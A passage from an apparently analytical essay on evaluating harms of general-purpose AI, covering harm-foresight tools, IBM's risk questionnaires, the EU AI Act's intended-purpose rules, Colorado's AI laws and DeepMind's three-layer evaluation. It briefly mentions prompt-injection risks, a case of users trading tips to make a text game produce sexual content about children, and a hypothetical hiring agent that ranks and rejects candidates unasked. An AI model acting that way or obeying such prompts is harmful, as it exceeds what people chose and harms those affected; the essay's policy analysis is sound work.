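A chatbot can be used in all 46 areas, and for many purposes in each. A farmer could ask it about a diseased crop, a dose of pesticide, a bank loan or a will. In UsesGen's scheme, the capability would vary from use to use, as would every other element. Herdel and colleagues consider complete coverage practically unattainable even for facial recognition, because each use can occur in so many contexts. The 96% therefore can't be used as an estimate for a general-purpose model, and testing such a model would first require a list of uses to compare against.

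Herdel and colleagues warn that the language model writing the list may also leave out risky uses at the margins because of its built-in safeguards. A company that wants to know how people could abuse its image generator might then get a list without the worst abuses.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by listing harms instead of uses. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, call the risks of language models "an open class" and think it unreasonable to expect anyone to identify them all. Each of their RiskCards describes one risk, with evidence of harm, the people it could affect, the conditions in which it does harm, and a sample prompt with a harmful output. Assessors choose the cards that fit an application and try to make the model produce each harm. If they have no specific use in mind, they work through the full set.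 This gives the evaluator of a general-purpose model a finite task, but the starter set contains only harms that someone has already documented.

### Helping developers think of more harms

AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to generate examples of harm to the different people a system could affect. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes these examples as vignettes, or short scenes. Farsight builds on AHA! and works inside the program where a developer writes prompts. It shows news reports of related incidents, along with uses, affected people and harms that a language model has generated and the developer can edit.

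Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight with 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Each participant first spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide (14 people used each). Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than in the first round, and those who used Farsight Lite listed 3 more. The written guide made almost no difference to the number.

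At first, most participants began with how the software could fail, but afterwards more of them began with who might use it and for what. That habit is useful for evaluating a general-purpose model, but imagining the different uses of an application was the difficulty participants mentioned most often.

It is uncertain whether the extra harms were worth adding. Seven researchers rated the harms for likelihood and severity, with three rating each harm, and the average ratings didn't change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that participants found more harms of the same quality. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale similar to the one for the compliance experts. Ratings this inconsistent could fail to show an improvement or a decline in quality. Participants disagreed too, for example about whether a maths tutor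 harms students who don't use it and feel left behind.

Other work tests official impact assessment forms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had 38 students take on roles such as product manager and use one of three existing forms to assess a general-purpose video chatbot or a version of it for job interviews. It concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. More recent tools use evidence from outside the development team. *ECHO* (2025) combines vignettes with ethical matrices, which set out the concerns of each affected group.

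*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with past incidents. The system compares the wording of their descriptions and eight features, such as the technology, the area of use and the kind of user. It shows the developer the five most relevant incidents and explains how something similar could happen with the new product. In a study with 21 people, participants pointed out considerations that the system lacked, so the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

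### Working from one use to its risks

Harms are easier to foresee when an organisation has already chosen a use for a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many tasks. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) propose a procedure for this case in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They distinguish six possible sources of risk: the broad area (such as hiring), the specific use (such as analysing videos of job interviews), the context (including who sees the output), the training data, the model and the prompt.

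They set four requirements. A team should consider all six sources, let the use determine which risks matter, put each question to the person who can answer it at the stage when the answer is available, and make the questions clear to people who know little about AI risks. Their trial version came about in five steps:

1. They picked five risks from IBM's catalogue: false statements, toxic output, hidden or hostile instructions in a prompt, breaches of the model's licence, and personal information in the data.
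2. Five researchers identified the conditions under which each risk could arise, 14 in total. One was that the training data contained falsehoods that nobody removed.
3. They turned every condition into one or more questions and added explanations.
4. They divided the questions among three questionnaires. The project's owner completes one when defining the use, and a data scientist completes the others when the organisation acquires the model and when it builds the application.
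5. The answers flag potential risks, and reviewers decide which of these are relevant to the use.

In an example from Piorkowski and colleagues, a tourist attraction wants a chatbot for its visitor centre. The owner reports that visitors will type their own questions and see the replies, so the procedure flags hostile prompts as a risk. The data scientist checks whether the model's developer removed toxic material from the training data. If the documentation doesn't mention this, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk, though they leave the final choice to the organisation. Under Canada's rules, by contrast, an unknown answer gets the lowest score.

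Some of these questions work without a list of uses. A chatbot that takes free text from the public is open to hostile prompts whatever else people ask it. The fifth step is weaker because reviewers judge relevance by the use the owner described. If they expect questions about opening hours, they may dismiss false statements as a minor risk and overlook the visitor with chest pain who asks whether to see a doctor. Piorkowski and colleagues offer an initial design and haven't yet shown that it helps teams find more risks. They also leave out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which they think need other methods.

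### What 960 people noticed and missed

Users may think of things that developers don't. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, 93% of whom used generative AI. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot, many of them adapted from real incidents. About half the participants read only how someone used the chatbot, and they then described what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong. Both groups then named a possible consequence.

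Participants who had read only about the use mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and false statements in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, although both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they experience themselves. The study's design may have contributed to these omissions, because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people imagine themselves causing harm.

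One scenario also gives a small test of foresight. In it, a bored person asks a chatbot for the addresses of fun places nearby. Of about twenty people who read only that, eight mentioned lost time and four mentioned bodily injury. Another group of roughly twenty also read about the failure, taken from a real incident, in which the chatbot gives out a stranger's name, email address and phone number. Ten of them mentioned the disclosure of personal information, compared with fewer than a fifth of the first group. This shows that people can miss a harm when the use looks harmless, but the scenario isn't typical. Li and colleagues found that people often named similar consequences whether or not they knew about the failure.

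The survey has a category for "unanticipated use", meaning a purpose that the developer or deployer didn't foresee or that falls outside the intended scope. Participants seldom mentioned it. The category's two scenarios involve a college teacher who uploads essays to check whether AI wrote them, and players who exchange tips for making a text game produce sexual stories about children. Experts in responsible AI accepted the label for both, but most had also picked other explanations, such as malicious use for the game. One expert doubted that anyone could call a use of a general-purpose chatbot unanticipated.

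Outsiders can check whether a developer anticipated a use only if the developer wrote down its expectations before launch. Without a dated list, they can't test a company's claim after an incident that nobody could have foreseen it, or a critic's claim that everybody foresaw it.

### Agreement with earlier writers and coverage of later harms

The 96% for UsesGen measures agreement with earlier writers, which is far from coverage of all possible uses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of a later catch carries the mark. If UsesGen's 138 uses were the marked fish and the 75 uses from the literature were the later catch, a 96% match would suggest about 144 uses in total (138 ÷ 0.96), and the list would lack only six.

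The estimate works only if the two lists are independent. GPT-4's training text probably included much of what people had written about facial recognition. Uses that nobody had written about would probably be missing from both lists, and the match would still be 96% however many of them there were. Herdel and colleagues accept that their figure reflects the range of uses in the literature and doesn't show that the list contains all possible uses.

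A simple count also doesn't show differences in risk, as with the questions about medicines in the earlier example. The smart glasses that UsesGen missed could do more harm than dozens of systems that control access to buildings, because they would let a wearer identify strangers in the street.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compares the negative impacts that language models generate with those in a large collection of news articles. News is closer to events than the research literature is, but it also contains predictions and covers some harms far more than others.

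The evaluation of RiskLens comes closer to a test over time. Tang and colleagues trained the system on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on products from the following twenty months. In 85.3% of comparisons, a language model rated its recommendations above those of a simpler system. The recommendations therefore still looked relevant for newer products, but the test didn't measure whether those products went on to cause similar harm.

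None of the evaluations of ExploreGen, Farsight and RiskLens compared predicted harms with the incidents that followed. The RiskLens data could support a first attempt, since it includes 1,688 incidents that the researchers added for the period from November 2024 to June 2026. Someone could generate predictions for the earlier products and check how many of the later incidents they match. The language model would need to have finished training before November 2024, because a newer one might repeat incidents from its training data instead of predicting them.

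### Whether a partial list is worth having

An incomplete list of harms is still better than none, which is the realistic alternative for many developers. Before building Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people at Google, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts. Developers can act on each harm a tool points out, even if it misses ten others. That is a good argument for making a list, but a weak one for approving a launch because a list exists. Herdel and colleagues warn that a language model's output can create a false sense of security. Long lists also take effort to use, and one developer felt overwhelmed by the 138 uses.

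A company could collect the facts needed to judge how much a partial list helps. It would have to finalize the list before launch, with entries specific enough to suggest a safeguard. After launch, it would need complaints, incident reports and a sample of real conversations, which people who hadn't seen the list would sort into uses and harms. The company could then calculate what share of the harms had been on the list, by number and by severity. Complaints and incident reports would miss harms that nobody reported, so the sample of conversations matters as much as the complaints.

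Even a high share wouldn't prove that the list helped, because the team might have thought of the same harms without it. To test this, a large company could randomly assign some product teams to use a tool like Farsight and others to use a short standard checklist, then compare the safeguards they add and the harms that follow. It would have to record why each team added each safeguard. Otherwise, when a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the correct prediction would look like a false alarm because the harm never appears among the incidents.

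## Sorting general-purpose systems by intended purpose: the EU AI Act and Colorado

Evaluating every AI system in detail would waste effort on spelling checkers and spam filters, so a law that requires evaluations also needs a rule for choosing which systems to evaluate. The European Union and the US state of Colorado both sorted systems by use. Software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan needs closer attention than software that tidies up a photograph. The EU AI Act defines a system's use mainly by what the provider says it is for, while the law Colorado passed in 2024 defined it by what the system did once an organisation deployed it. Both rules are easy to apply to a loan-scoring model, but a chatbot that answers any request has no single use to sort by.

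### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the setting and conditions the provider specifies for that use. This purpose is determined by what the provider says in its instructions, sales and promotional material, public statements and technical documents, not by how customers actually use the product.

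A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Some deployers must also carry out the Article 27 assessment.

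Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and managers start using it to pick staff for redundancy. The firm didn't intend this but could have predicted it, so Article 9 requires it to evaluate the risk.

That duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, which depends on their stated purpose. For example, the provider of a general writing assistant might forbid customers to use it for hiring. A recruiter could still paste in forty CVs and ask for a ranking. This misuse is easy to foresee, but if the assistant isn't high-risk, Article 9 doesn't require the provider to evaluate it.

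### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It followed EU product-safety law, which works well when manufacturers know what their product is for.

Member states and the European Parliament then tried to fit general-purpose AI into the scheme. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that general-purpose systems should meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements if customers could use them for high-risk purposes. A provider would be exempt if it explicitly and in good faith excluded all such uses in its instructions. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used.

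The final Act of 2024 is closer to the Parliament's approach. A separate chapter gives providers of general-purpose models duties that don't depend on any particular use. The Act also defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. But whether a system is high-risk still depends on its intended purpose, and the Act doesn't explain how to determine the intended purpose of a product that its provider advertises for everything. The Act could be read to mean that such a product has none of the listed high-risk purposes, and so is never high-risk, or that it has all of them.

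### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take the second reading. Paragraph 12 covers systems that a provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider's materials don't consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. This applies especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

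The materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, instructions and advertisements. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

Suppose three companies sell the same assistant. The first advertises it as "help with anything at work" and sets no limits. The second forbids its use in hiring, but its website has a video of a recruiter using the assistant to rank CVs. The third sells it for drafting and translating documents, forbids every use listed in Annex III and shows no examples of those uses. Under paragraph 12, the first two assistants are high-risk and the third isn't.

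Without this rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by describing its system vaguely, while a competitor that honestly described its product as a hiring tool would have to meet them. Because vague descriptions now count against the provider, the benefits office's chatbot in the earlier example stays outside the high-risk category only if the provider's materials consistently present it as a source of general information and don't suggest that officers use it to judge claims.

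Paragraph 12 may be open to a legal challenge, however. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends and specifies, and the Commission writes two paragraphs earlier that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to decide what the purpose includes. This is easy to defend for the company that advertises help with anything at work, since that includes hiring. It is harder to defend for a provider that lists some ordinary uses and doesn't mention hiring. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

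The Commission's guidelines aren't final either. The Commission was supposed to publish them by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, no final version appears to have been published. Even so, Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need written reasons.

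Providers classify their own systems under an authority's supervision. A provider can also argue that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it has to document that assessment before launch. Self-classification creates the same incentive to understate risk as self-assessment in Canada, but it is easier for the regulator to check because advertisements and terms of service are public. An official, a journalist or a competitor can compare them without access to the company's files.

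### Applying the rule to a usage policy

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include education, employment, credit, insurance, essential government services, migration and law enforcement. The list is similar to Annex III, so a reader might conclude that the policies exclude high-risk uses.

OpenAI's policy probably doesn't exclude these uses in the sense of paragraph 12, because it allows them if a human reviews the result. Under the AI Act, human review doesn't by itself take a system off the list. Software intended for evaluating job candidates is high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, and the provider must then design it for human oversight. A recruiter who has an assistant rank forty CVs, and then reads them all, follows OpenAI's policy but is using the assistant for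 a listed purpose.

A provider that wanted to keep a general assistant out of the high-risk category would have to forbid its use for ranking candidates and for every other listed purpose, and remove any customer story or tutorial about those uses. It would lose revenue, since employers and banks are valuable customers. Under paragraph 12, a provider can therefore either give up part of the market or accept the duties that come with it. It could also offer a restricted general assistant and a separate hiring tool that it evaluates properly. That would probably be best for job applicants, because the provider would then evaluate one known use.

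A written exclusion doesn't stop anyone from using an assistant to rank CVs, though. The draft guidelines are about what a provider says, so a provider with consistent documents can satisfy them even if its assistant still ranks CVs on request. The Council's 2022 version was stricter, because it didn't accept an exclusion if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system, and it required providers to act when they learned of misuse.

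### Harms that remain outside

A provider that follows paragraph 12 perfectly can still have a dangerous product. The questions about combining medicines in the first example aren't on the Annex III list, which covers access to healthcare benefits but not a chatbot's answers to a worried user. Nor does the list include emotional dependence on a chatbot or false information about a private person. (If a provider presents a chatbot as a tool for diagnosis, it may count as a medical device, but a general assistant usually comes with a statement that it isn't one.)

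Paragraph 12 could unintentionally bring some of these harms within the scope of required risk management. If an assistant is high-risk because its provider advertises it for every use, its intended purpose includes every use, so the provider's risk management should in principle cover questions about medicines. But once the provider excludes hiring, credit and the other listed uses, it no longer has to evaluate conversations about medicines, even though they are as frequent and dangerous as before.

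The Commission can add new uses to the list, and the Act provides for an annual review. But under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a comparable risk. Advising people on their medication or acting as a companion would be hard to fit under areas such as employment or migration, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act. The Commission can also add a use only after someone has recognised the harm, which takes longer than it takes chatbot users to start a new use.

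Uses can also change after the sale. If a deployer deliberately turns a general assistant into a high-risk system, the Act gives it the duties of a provider. This sensibly places the duties on the party that knows the new use, but that party may know very little about the model. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk category can therefore also leave the deployer without the documents it needs.

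Responsibility is even less clear when a system's purpose changes without anyone deciding to change it, as when benefits officers gradually start to consult a chatbot about claims. The provider can't see this change in its own documents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility moves along the chain of companies, which may settle some of these cases.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, make the problem harder because they can arrive at a high-risk use on their own. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists complex and agentic systems among the topics on which the Commission offers criteria. If a manager tells an agent to "fill the vacancy in accounts by Friday", it may search for candidates, rank them and reject most of them by email, although the manager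 never chose to use AI for ranking. A person who ranks candidates with a chatbot can at least read the usage policy first, but with an agent, the provider would have to build the exclusion into the software so that it stops and refers the decision to a human. For such systems, it would make sense to test whether the limits work, in addition to checking whether the documents agree.

### The 2026 amendment and its dates

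None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Accounts of the amendment give different dates because it went through several stages. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, just before the old deadline.

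Legislators justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and guidance, and member states that hadn't yet set up their national authorities. They argued that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. The Commission was partly responsible, since its guidelines on classification were more than three months late. A provider could fairly object to meeting duties before it can find out whether they apply. For people who apply for jobs or benefits, the delay means another sixteen months in which organisations can use such systems without the evaluation the Act promised.

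The original Act already gave existing systems a grace period, and the amendment clarifies what that period covers. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a type of high-risk system on the EU market before a cut-off date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This suits a machine that stays the same for years. A provider of generative AI updates its models often and could soon lose the exemption, but it wouldn't lose it if people started using the system for something else while the design stayed the same.

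In two other places, the amendment changes how much the provider's intent matters. It narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes software for convenience or efficiency. But legislators decided that a stated purpose was not a good enough test for certain sexualised-image tools. A new ban on these tools can apply whatever the provider intended, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

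### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's original law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), instead classed an AI system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about access to, or the cost or terms of, education, jobs, loans, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. The law counted any AI output, expressly including generated content, as a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter its outcome.

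When the recruiter uses a writing assistant to rank forty CVs, whether the assistant counts as high-risk in the EU depends first on how its provider's materials describe its intended use. In Colorado, the employer would have been deploying a high-risk system as soon as the ranking helped determine whom it hired, whatever the provider had written.

The employer would then have had to complete an impact assessment, and repeat it at least once a year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, intended uses, context of use, input data and outputs. It also had to analyse known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and explain how the employer had reduced them and would monitor the system and protect users. After a modification, the employer also had to report how closely its use of the system had matched the developer's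 intended uses. Few evaluation procedures require this comparison. Repeated every year, it would have been a practical way to detect uses that shift after sale, but the law required it only after a modification.

Developers and deployers also had a duty to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability. The duty covered only risks from intended and contracted uses for developers, but had no such limit for deployers. Those who complied with the detailed requirements were presumed in court to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this. The presumption gave companies a reason to do the assessments, but it might also have encouraged them to treat completing the paperwork as the goal.

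A chatbot that gave people information, made recommendations and answered questions was exempt from the high-risk category if its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption didn't apply if the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the policy alone couldn't protect an employer who used it to choose staff.

The law covered a wide range of uses but only one kind of harm, discrimination, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice on medicines would have been outside it. The woman who lost housing benefit after a wrong answer about her lease would probably have had no protection either, because the office never made a decision about her.

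### How Colorado delayed the law and then replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before its February 2026 effective date, according to the National Law Review. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, soon signed a letter promising to revise it, citing concerns from the technology industry.

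This took them two years. In August 2025 Rodriguez proposed a rewrite that would have changed who was liable for harm. Industry leaders warned that it would drive AI development out of the state, and when the bill faced defeat he changed it so that it only delayed the law, according to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The new start date was 30 June 2026. The governor set up a working group in October 2025, and legislators adopted its March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

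Meanwhile Elon Musk's company xAI had sued the state, and the US Department of Justice had joined the case. They argued that the law was unconstitutional and put America's lead in AI at risk, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says instead that Weiser confirmed he wouldn't enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Both may be true. The 2024 law never took effect, and Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026.

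The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes the duty of care about discrimination and the requirements that deployers do impact assessments and run a risk-management programme. Deployers must instead tell people when they use automated technology to influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain it and the technology's part in it. People can correct wrong data and request a review by a trained human who can overturn the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get sixty days to fix a violation. Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

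In 2024 developers had to describe the "reasonably foreseeable uses" of their systems to deployers, but in 2026 the wording changed to "intended uses". Developers must still disclose known risks and known harmful uses, but they no longer have to anticipate uses they didn't intend.

The exemption for chatbots also changed. It now applies only if nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and if its usage policy prohibits such use. Like the Commission's paragraph 12, this test covers marketing as well as the policy. OpenAI's October 2025 policy would probably fail it too, because it allows such uses with human review. Failing would have little effect on the developer, though, because its duties apply only where it marketed, configured or sold the system for such decisions.

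| | EU AI Act with the draft guidelines | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | A listed use that the provider states or leaves open | A substantial part in a consequential decision | A material influence on a consequential decision |
| How a general chatbot stays outside | The provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | Its policy bans harmful content, and it plays no substantial part in such decisions | Nobody intends or markets it for such decisions, and its policy forbids them |
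| Evaluation before use | Risk management by the provider and a rights assessment by some deployers | Impact assessment by the deployer | None, but developers document known risks |
| Start | 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

### What each side wanted in Colorado

Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that technology firms, investors and business leaders feared the 2024 law would hold back innovation. Others worried about the cost to any company with customers or employees in the state, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes a fear that firms would avoid Colorado. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the rules, also called them unworkable, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Rodriguez later told CBS News (2026) that the law had been "pretty aggressive"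 and that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

Consumer advocates thought legislators had removed the most useful parts. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, describes the duty of care, risk management and other lost requirements as important for safety and testing. A right to an explanation helps only people who have already lost a job or a flat. If the software rejects older people twice as often, one rejected applicant can't see it, but an impact assessment could have found it before anyone applied. The strongest law would have had both, because the new right gives individuals something to act on, while an assessment in a company's files might have done little for them.

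The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody can say whether companies would have left the state or whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination. The cost of the new rules is also uncertain. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado's Department of Law hasn't published an estimate.

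The argument has now moved to those draft rules, which the department issued in October 2026. They presume that an automated output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence of an independent review at the time. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That is logically fair, but an outsider can almost never prove that a chatbot's suggestion changed an officer's mind, and only the company can keep records of how the officer decided. Without some presumption, "a human made the decision" would be a defence in nearly every case. EPIC and two other consumer groups argue that the draft rules are still too weak and would let deployers avoid responsibility.

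### The case for and against sorting by use

The main argument for sorting by use is that harm depends far more on what people do with a model than on the model itself. The same language model can suggest a birthday poem and reject a mortgage application, and an evaluator who treated both alike would waste most of the effort. The Commission describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate for this reason. Decisions about jobs, loans and benefits are also worth evaluating because an organisation knows the context, a person bears the consequences, and someone can check and reverse the result. Sorting by use also spares small developers of harmless tools the paperwork.

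Critics can still object that the method works only for harms caused by organisations' decisions. In the office chatbot example, most of the risk came from the questions about medicines, where no organisation decided anything and any harm would fall on the user who took the advice. Sorting by intended use also rewards careful wording, since two identical systems can be subject to different duties because their sales material differs.

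Replacing purpose with foreseeability wouldn't solve this by itself. For a model that answers anything, nearly every misuse is foreseeable in a general sense, so every chatbot would be high-risk and the category would no longer help anyone decide where to direct effort. The EU's new ban avoids this problem by naming one specific harm and tying the provider's duty to whether its safeguards work. Colorado also passed a separate law on conversational AI services in 2026. Both legislatures have kept the sorting rule for decisions about people and added rules for particular products or harms. This can work for harms that legislators already know about, but for the rest, someone has to evaluate the general-purpose model itself before anyone has chosen a use for it.

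## Testing the model, its users and society: Google DeepMind's three-layer proposal

In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a way to evaluate a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on a use for it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* divides the evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test what the model can produce. At the human interaction layer, they study how it affects the people who use it. At the systemic impact layer, they measure how it affects society, the economy and the natural environment once many people use it. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

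The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a plant separately and add up the results, which works for a fixed process in a closed setting. Where people and software interact freely, an accident can happen even though every part works. For example, a chatbot may pass a test by correctly stating the maximum dose of a painkiller, but a user who takes that dose may still overdose by also taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug.

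### Misinformation at the three layers

The proposal uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or measure how often it repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. But a false output, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, so evaluators also need to measure how credible an output looks and how much it matters to the public. In May 2023, an AI-generated image was believable and newsworthy enough that several news outlets reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell.

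At the human interaction layer, evaluators test whether people can tell synthetic content from real content, and whether talking with the model changes their beliefs. They also need to check whether people stop believing true things. This layer needs its own tests because some effects on people can't be found by examining the model's output. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, readers may find the unlabeled items more accurate, including false ones.

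At the systemic layer, researchers can track trust in the news and in political institutions, or measure how much of what people read and watch is synthetic. One study compared places with different levels of access to a generative AI system, looking at activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. If people stop answering questions in public, everyone loses a source of human knowledge, even if the AI system's private answers are all correct.

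### Which layers evaluators test

The DeepMind team also collected every evaluation of a generative system it knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary of the results, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters covered only text. The team found four evaluations of audio and none of video.

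Even well-covered harms had narrow tests. Of the collection's 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 60 covered only text. Several discrimination tests covered gender or skin colour but not age, religion, disability or social class. The proposal also describes a test that counted harmless word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", as stereotypes.

The lack of tests at the upper layers matters because many harms seem to arise there. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,901 AI incidents involving companies listed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and used language models to code where each harm arose, using the same three layers. It placed 1,107 incidents at the capability layer, 472 in human interaction and 315 at the systemic layer. The two upper layers therefore account for about 42% of incidents, compared with 14% of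 the evaluations in 2023. The comparison is loose because the incidents include older kinds of AI, such as driver assistance, and the incident databases depend on what the media report.

The companies' warnings to investors have a similar gap. For 44% of the incidents at the capability layer, the company never disclosed that type of risk in its filings. The figure was 58% for human interaction and 60% for systemic impact. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that the filings are meant to protect investors, so they mention harm to the public mainly when it could cost the company money.

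Later research gives little sign that evaluators have closed the gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and the environment had also declined. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

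The survey leaves out tests of effects on people and society because these depend on how someone deploys a model, so it can't show whether testing at the upper layers has caught up. It does show that developers are reporting less about properties they can measure without any users. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which better methods alone wouldn't change.

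Two 2026 publications cover the upper layers more directly. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), people who take part in safety tests typically rate the model's outputs rather than use the model themselves. Google, for example, asked experts to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts could say whether an answer was accurate, but not how much it would help a novice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon.

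### How the US profile divides risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on generative AI in July 2024. The guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks, ranging from help with weapons and confident false statements to environmental damage and copyright infringement. It distinguishes risks at the level of the model or system, risks in a specific application, and risks to the wider "ecosystem" beyond any one organisation. These levels are close to DeepMind's, except that the middle one covers the application rather than the people who use the model.

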